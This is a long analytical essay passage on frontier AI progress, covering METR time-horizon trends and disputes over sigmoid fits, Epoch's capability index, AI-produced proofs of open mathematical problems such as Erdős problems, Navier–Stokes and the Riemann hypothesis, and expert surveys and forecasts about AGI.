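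On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading too much into the numbers. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs, and the people who attempt them know no more about the project than a new hire would. A model's success rate also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always completed about a third of these tasks, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

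### From seconds to hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's task suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Larger |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Larger |

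Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth has since sped up. When METR (2026) introduced the larger suite, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or about 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year, and also on the tasks, since the original suite gave 165 days for the period since 2023. Most later estimates are around four months, or eightfold growth a year.

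The measurements have also become much less precise. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has few tasks that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that range spans about 15 months of progress.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than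 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's, and that at 80% reliability they have grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on its researchers' tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours.

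These figures support Naam's view of the level of capability. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model. The figures give less support to his view of growth. By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But these are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may hand over different kinds of work as agents improve.

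### A broader index and a finished test

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each LLM an ability, so Epoch can compare LLMs that were never tested on the same benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index's units have no meaning outside the index, whereas everyone understands an hour of work.

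On Epoch's capability index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, a similar pace, so the index shows no slowdown through September 2026.

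Progress inside Anthropic may have accelerated. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and reported in November that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that the scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so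 outsiders can't judge it.

Scores on a single benchmark can level off because models already answer nearly all its questions correctly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. It also reports that Epoch, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Scores can't pass 100%, so they will level off even if models keep getting better at mathematics. Time horizons have no such maximum, but to measure longer ones, somebody has to build longer tasks and find out how long they take people.

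### A plateau that the next model passed

Exponential growth in anything physical has to end eventually, and many growth curves end by bending into an S shape, or sigmoid. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit such a curve at least as well as an exponential, and that growth had already passed its steepest point. They fitted this formula:

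h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

The horizon h depends on a model's release date d. Long before the turning point, σ(x) is almost equal to eˣ, so the curve looks exponential. The curve reaches half of γ at the turning point, then levels off towards γ. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025.

The data were the horizons of 15 frontier models:

- from 2019 to 2023, GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-3.5 (March 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) and its November 2023 version
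- from 2024, GPT-4o (May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), o1-preview (September), a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) and o1 (December)
- from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), o3 (April), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August) and GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November)

Only three of the 15 came out after the supposed turning point, so the evidence for levelling off rests mostly on those three.

Ge and colleagues don't give a number for γ, but a sigmoid's plateau is always twice its value at the turning point. The horizon was a little under two hours for o3, released shortly before the turning point, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released shortly after. The plateau must therefore be roughly three to four and a half hours. The next frontier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, a result METR added in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. Claude Opus 4.6,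 which METR added eleven days after the preprint's date, reached about 12 hours. Any one of these estimates could be badly off, but the estimate for Mythos was higher still.

The way Ge and colleagues fitted their curve helps explain the mistake. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so predicting 10 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 5 adds only 25 to the total, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds 188. The curve's shape therefore depends mostly on the last few models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error.

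A sigmoid also implies that growth slows well before the plateau, which is easier to check than the plateau itself. Its proportional growth rate is δ₁ · (1 − h/γ), which falls as the horizon h approaches the plateau γ and has already halved at the turning point. If horizons doubled every seven months in the early years, they should have been doubling only every 14 months by June 2025, but METR's doubling time got shorter.

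Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which the horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, and r is the ability added by training in reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own sigmoid. If both double in a year, their product roughly quadruples. Once b levels off, the product only doubles, and once r levels off too, growth stops. They estimated that base ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Something similar has happened in other technologies. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each taking over when the last reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody paid for another generation.

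The second model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. By then, actual models had exceeded both. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's August 2025 horizon would have grown to about five and a half hours by May 2026, when METR listed Mythos at 16 hours or more. The forecast's dates were wrong, but the idea behind it could still be right. If progress comes from a series of breakthroughs, the trend will last only as long as researchers keep finding them, and a chart of past horizons can't show whether they will.

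Ge and colleagues offered their curve as a plausible rival, not as proof of a plateau, and wrote that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone." METR makes a similar argument against fitting sigmoids at all, because when the data cover only the early, exponential-looking part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements can move the estimated plateau enormously.

### Equal multiples, unequal gains

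Both sides of that dispute treat the horizon as a measure of ability, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as much as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from the data.

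The curve was nearly straight, except for an almost flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. A model that can just manage 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to manage 30-minute ones, which increases its horizon tenfold. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. On all 12 measures tested, the new curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, though many of the differences were small. It mainly changed the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons fell within the flat stretch.

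They do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale where each step multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly. On that scale, exponential growth in horizons is steady growth in ability, much like the rise of Epoch's index. People who find one chart alarming and the other reassuring may be looking at the same progress in different units.

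Nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest METR tasks in the data used. If difficulty rose steeply there, perhaps because projects of several weeks require a kind of planning that shorter ones don't, horizons would almost stop growing even if ability kept rising at the same rate. If the difficulty curve had another flat stretch there, horizons would jump with little improvement in ability. Until someone has checked which is the case, a bend in METR's chart is weak evidence of a ceiling or an explosion in capability.

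### How long do trends last?

A trend's age may help predict when it will end, even if the data can't. Alexander proposes the Lindy rule, which he also used to estimate how long the next discovery would take, as a default for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, making it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

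To derive this number, assume that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its total length is 7/u years. It ends within two years if 7/u is less than 9, which means that u is more than 7/9. The probability of that is

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 2/9 ≈ 22%.

By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years. That figure is the median. Alexander says a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but the average remaining life under this form of the Pareto distribution is infinite, because a few extremely long trends outweigh all the others.

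Alexander uses the rule to put the burden of proof on people who expect progress to stop soon, so it matters whether the 22% is reliable. There is no evidence that technological trends follow this distribution, and he admits that he doesn't know what assuming it means for AI. A Pareto distribution with a larger exponent, under which long trends are rarer, gives a higher figure. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1, for example, the chance is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

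The answer also depends on when the trend began, and Alexander concedes that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

| Start of the trend | Age in mid-2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The era of scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in METR's horizons, 2024 | 2.5 years | 44% |

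The last row poses the biggest problem for his argument. He says a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened considerably around 2024. Under his rule, the current rate of growth therefore has a much shorter expected life than he calculated. The rule also covers changes in either direction, so some of that 44% is the chance that progress speeds up.

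The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is doubtful too. On the last day of a seven-year trend, the rule would still give a 78% chance of two more years. The rule also ignores what people know about the process. For example, a candle that has burned for three hours and has a centimetre left will not burn for another three. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and offers the rule only for people who claim no understanding of it. But people know something about what drives LLM progress, including how quickly its costs have grown.

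His examples of forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early are more useful than the number. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, and United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that birth rates would stop falling, but both trends continued. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases can't show how often such forecasts fail. They do show that knowing a trend must end doesn't help forecasters predict when.

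If a 16-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 1,024 hours in two years, or about six months of full-time work. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 170 hours, or one month of full-time work.

### What a trend can rule out

Trends are the strongest evidence against proposed ceilings that models have already passed. In March 2025, Ruthenis thought LLMs were no better at staying on target than GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 36 seconds. Five months later, GPT-5's horizon was more than two hours. That is hard to reconcile with his claim, at least for well-defined tasks that a program can score. He could reply that he expected reinforcement learning to help with such tasks, and METR's November results on judgement give him some support.

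Models have also done better than expected when they must answer without writing out any reasoning, the setting where the theorems about shallow circuits apply. The median forecast from researchers using data up to April 2026 was that time horizons in this setting could exceed seven minutes by 2028. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra's was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and almost certainly above seven. The theorems still hold, since they guarantee failure only on long enough inputs, but the practical limit is higher than the forecast implied.

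A trend gives very little evidence about ceilings still far ahead. If time horizons followed a sigmoid with a plateau of 1,600 hours, most of a working year, a model at 16 hours would be at 1% of the plateau. Horizons would still be growing at 99% of the original rate, with a doubling time of 4.04 months instead of 4. A measurement with a range of 5 to 66 hours could not detect that difference. Even at 160 hours, the growth rate would have fallen by only a tenth.

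A real ceiling would show up as shrinking proportional gains across several successive models on a test that still had many unsolved tasks. The evidence would be stronger if other tests showed the same slowdown while developers kept increasing compute and improving their methods. If investment had largely stopped, the same slowdown could appear, but the cause would be a practical limit.

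## Systems at work: can they produce new knowledge?

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so its trend mostly concerns work that people already know how to do. Sceptics often claim that LLMs must stop there, because they can recombine what people know but can't discover anything. That claim became much easier to test in 2026, when AI companies began announcing solutions to previously unsolved problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

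### What counts as new

The claim is hard to state precisely, because most new results apply old ideas to new problems. The writer Jon Udell, whom Simon Willison (2024) quotes, doesn't expect LLMs to produce genuinely novel ideas. But he thinks such ideas are very rare and that most creative work recombines known ones.

Every theorem in mathematics could be called a recombination of old material. Proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, normally rest on three standard axioms combined by fixed rules. So if recombining old material can't be discovery, mathematicians have never discovered anything either.

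A sceptic therefore needs a narrower claim. One is that LLMs never produce an interesting truth that nobody knew before, which a single example would refute. Another is that they do so only when a person supplies the important idea, and testing that requires a record of who did what. A third is that LLMs never invent a concept that opens up a new field. That is very hard to test, because it can take decades to see which concepts matter. Hardly any people invent such a concept either, so it would be an odd test of human-level reasoning.

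RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) raises the separate problem that high test scores may only show that a model saw the questions in training. Open problems avoid this because a solution nobody has found can't be in the training data.

### Reasons to discount a claimed discovery

In 2025, people on LessWrong debated whether any LLM had yet produced a novel insight. Some thought a few examples would prove little, since even random words will eventually contain an insight. They wanted to know whether anyone could get an LLM to produce and recognise insights by itself, at the rate that scientists do. In *AI Daydreaming*, Gwern suggested that one reason an LLM might not do this is that developers freeze its parameters after training, which leaves it like an amnesiac.

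Cole Wyeth, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, gave a more practical list in a comment from around October 2025. Whenever he read that an LLM had proved an important conjecture, he expected the story to fall apart, and so far it always had, for at least one of four reasons:

- The LLM had only written code that went through a list of cases or improved a numerical bound.
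- An expert had worked with it for so long that it wasn't clear who was driving the proof.
- The result wasn't new, or people proved or improved it independently soon afterwards.
- Nobody seemed to care about the result.

These four things are worth checking, but they don't count equally against a claim. If an LLM works out which cases matter and then writes a program to check them, it has done what a mathematician would get credit for. People also make the same discovery at the same time without copying each other. Human steering is the most serious of the four, because it could mean the LLM only filled in details.

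### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and AI systems had solved several by early 2026. These results were hard to interpret because some Erdős problems are central to whole fields, while others had attracted so little attention that a modest effort was enough to solve them. To help Epoch AI address this, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of 1,217 Erdős problems, chose the 68 he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each problem had to be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

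Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first runs. Each model worked alone and had one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem. It had mathematical software and a library of papers but no internet access. To succeed, it had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checked that it settled the exact statement Epoch had set.

Four of the five models solved no problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and three more when Epoch allowed larger budgets and repeated attempts.

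| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Epoch AI concludes that such breakthroughs are "real but still fairly uncommon".

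The failures may partly reflect the requirement to use Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before formalising it.

The five successes hold up well against Wyeth's list. Nobody steered the model, nobody had published a solution, and an expert had judged the problems important before any model attempted them. Astra's counterexample for problem 74 should count too, since mathematicians get credit for counterexamples, even if finding one is arguably closer to search than to insight.

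### A fluid that speeds up without limit

OpenAI's best-known claim is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A singularity wouldn't require infinite energy. If a swirl shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume quadruples, so its total energy halves. But viscosity tends to smooth out the motion before a singularity can form.

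OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. Clay's rules allow an outside force in a disproof, but Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) calls this a controversial loophole. The result leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force.

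OpenAI's staff gave the agents a lot of direction. They chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of Clay's problems, and told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof. Once the agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's programming system, to pass useful findings between groups. By this account, people managed the research and the agents produced the mathematics in the prompts, but outsiders have to take most of that on trust.

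Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they had built singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be too irregular to meet Clay's conditions. The agents recombined known ideas in the sense that they relied on this method, but they also took the remaining step, which nobody had managed, of getting a singularity from a smooth force.

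Whether they took it independently is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on related problems, and the two had kept drafts in Codex. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on that work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication. At first the company couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The pair's verified result was for the Euler equations with a force, so copying it wouldn't have been enough to solve Navier–Stokes.

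A Lean proof makes it very likely that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a false proof that factors x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the false proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. For one bound, the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They say the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

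Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. Wyeth's complaint that nobody cares about such results doesn't apply here, because other mathematicians have already used this one. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start from OpenAI's solution and construct, for any given smooth flow, a nearby flow with a singularity.

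### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a particular function lie on one line. Whether it is true determines how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so nobody could prove the hypothesis by checking them one at a time.

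Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude now has much better support than when he announced it. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean's shared library certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several proof checkers accepted it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked the files and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three axioms. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, but its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance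 before it awards the prize.

An expert worked with the model for months, so Wyeth's point about steering clearly matters. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of transformations on which the argument depends, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, so it's hard to believe that he supplied all the important ideas and Claude only filled in the details. But this is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

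No one has yet read the whole proof, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Until people understand the proof, they can't tell whether it contains a new idea or combines a huge number of old ones. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compared Alpöge to someone who had found the right volume in a library of every possible book.

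Blind search would never find a correct proof in such a library. With 30 symbols and 3,000 characters to a page, there are about 10⁴⁴³¹ possible pages. A system that finds a proof, like a mathematician, needs some way to tell which directions are promising.

On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge also posted a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes singularity with no outside force. The claim depends on a file of numerical data that they hadn't released by late November, so nobody else could fully check it.

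### Hundreds of results from an unreleased model

The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs took months of expert attention or millions of dollars. OpenAI's release of 6 October suggests that smaller results need much less. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company published 722 manuscripts after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. The 372 groups amount to roughly one for every 11 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

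If that is accurate, human steering can't explain these results. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, and quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims about single agents and single prompts as unverified until people can replicate them with the model. His doubt is about how the model got the proofs, which is separate from whether they are correct. OpenAI has published Lean versions of many of the proofs, and mathematicians still have to assess the rest.

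Three weeks later OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how fast algorithms can be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could examine it. If they confirm the disproof, people who use another unproved conjecture about computation to argue that language models have a limit will have reason to be more cautious.

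The same announcement included half of another Clay problem, on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but not that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, which said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which is still unpublished.

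Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. In his view, mathematicians had lacked labour more than ideas, and the model supplied that labour. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

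### Research that no program can check

All these successes are in mathematics, where Lean can identify a correct proof among any number of failed attempts. Medicine and materials science have no comparable checker, as Hindustan Times points out, so if nobody can explain an answer in those fields, no software can certify it.

AI research is another test, and one that AI companies have good reason to want their systems to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave questions from two unpublished research projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer strictly. Still, the agents' engineering was good enough to carry out the projects,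 while their judgement fell short. METR later found much the same when it asked models to design new tests for AI.

### One success and many failures

The claim that LLMs cannot discover anything new covers every LLM and every problem, so one clean success refutes it. The Erdős runs produced five. They are less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, but they are better evidence on this point because Epoch published the rules and nobody helped the model. A sceptic could object that the whole system made the discoveries, including its software tools and the proof checker, but people use LLMs this way, and mathematicians use such tools too.

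Failures can't establish the opposite claim in the same way. If each of Astra's 172 unsuccessful attempts had had a 1.7% chance of success, there would still have been about a 5% chance of them all failing. Even a true success rate of zero would apply only to one model with one budget. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, so at least 12 that Astra had failed to solve were solved within about two months. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

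No case so far refutes the narrower claims. People posed all the famous problems in these cases, and in at least two of them had also developed the techniques the proofs rely on. Someone who thinks LLMs can only extend existing methods could point to the mass gap problem, where Witten sees no method to extend. If an LLM solved it without a person supplying the idea, that view would be very hard to defend. Continued failure would show much less, because every physicist and mathematician who has tried has also failed.

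## Expert judgement and the record of past predictions

Witten's guess about the mass gap concerns one problem that he knows well. AI researchers answering surveys judge a much broader question, whether today's methods can lead to general intelligence. No theorem, experiment or trend has settled that question, so informed opinion has some value. But small changes to a survey question can change what the answers mean, and experts have been badly wrong about AI, sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic.

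### What most AI researchers doubted in 2025

The best-known survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two thirds worked mainly at universities, and a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

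Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% figure is based on the answers of some 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to respond. The survey took place between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing, so respondents may have interpreted "current AI approaches" in different ways.

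The Decoder's headline replaces "current approaches" with "language models". This matters little, since anyone who doubts that scaling all the current approaches will be enough should also doubt that scaling one of them will. The headline also leaves out scaling, which matters more because a researcher may think that bigger versions of today's LLMs won't reach AGI but that an LLM with a better way of learning would.

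Doubt about scaling is therefore a much weaker claim than belief in a fundamental limit. The survey counts every "unlikely" as the same answer, whatever the reason for it. Toby Ord could answer "unlikely" because he thinks further reinforcement learning will cost too much. Sutton could do so because he thinks LLMs need a new learning algorithm, which he is trying to build. Ruthenis could do so because he thinks something is missing, though it may be only a slight tweak to the architecture. LeCun would also answer "unlikely", and of the four he comes closest to believing in a fundamental limit.

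The share of respondents who call it unlikely that scaling will produce AGI doesn't show how confident they are. If every respondent gave it a 30% chance, all of them would call it unlikely, and a headline could report unanimous doubt even though none of them thought it impossible.

Another survey question asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs follow explicit rules to manipulate symbols. AAAI reports that 61.8% of those who answered said at least half, while 38.2% said a quarter or less. It's unclear what half would mean in practice. An LLM that writes a proof in Lean relies on a symbolic proof checker, which one respondent might count as half the system and another as a minor tool. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as whether neural networks alone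 will be enough, and reports that the vast majority said no. Someone who expects an LLM with a Python interpreter to reach human level could also say no.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a different question and got a seemingly much more optimistic answer. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

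Combining the experts' two medians gives a rough overall probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are cautious, but the definition was demanding. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The two surveys are compatible, because AAAI asked how AGI might be reached and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether it will be. LeCun, for example, could think AGI is likely before 2100 but expect it to come from world models. So the remaining 20% isn't an estimate of the chance that LLMs have a fundamental limit, because it includes cases where AGI stays too expensive or the panel can't agree that it has arrived, and excludes cases where LLMs stall but something else succeeds.

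The same survey included forecasts that people can check sooner. The longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected models to reach eight hours by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to eight hours by then would mean one doubling roughly every 20 months, whereas METR had for years measured a doubling every seven months or faster. The experts were therefore forecasting a sharp slowdown, which had not begun when the survey closed.

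According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. This is a reason to discount experts' pessimism about the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because people can underestimate the speed of progress on tests and still be right that models will be unable to do some part of professional work for decades.

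### How a question about progress went wrong

An earlier survey of the same panel shows how much wording can matter. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” (2025)* argues that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. If so, respondents who expected progress to stop had no suitable option and would probably have chosen "slow", so the share for "slow" can't show how many of them there were.

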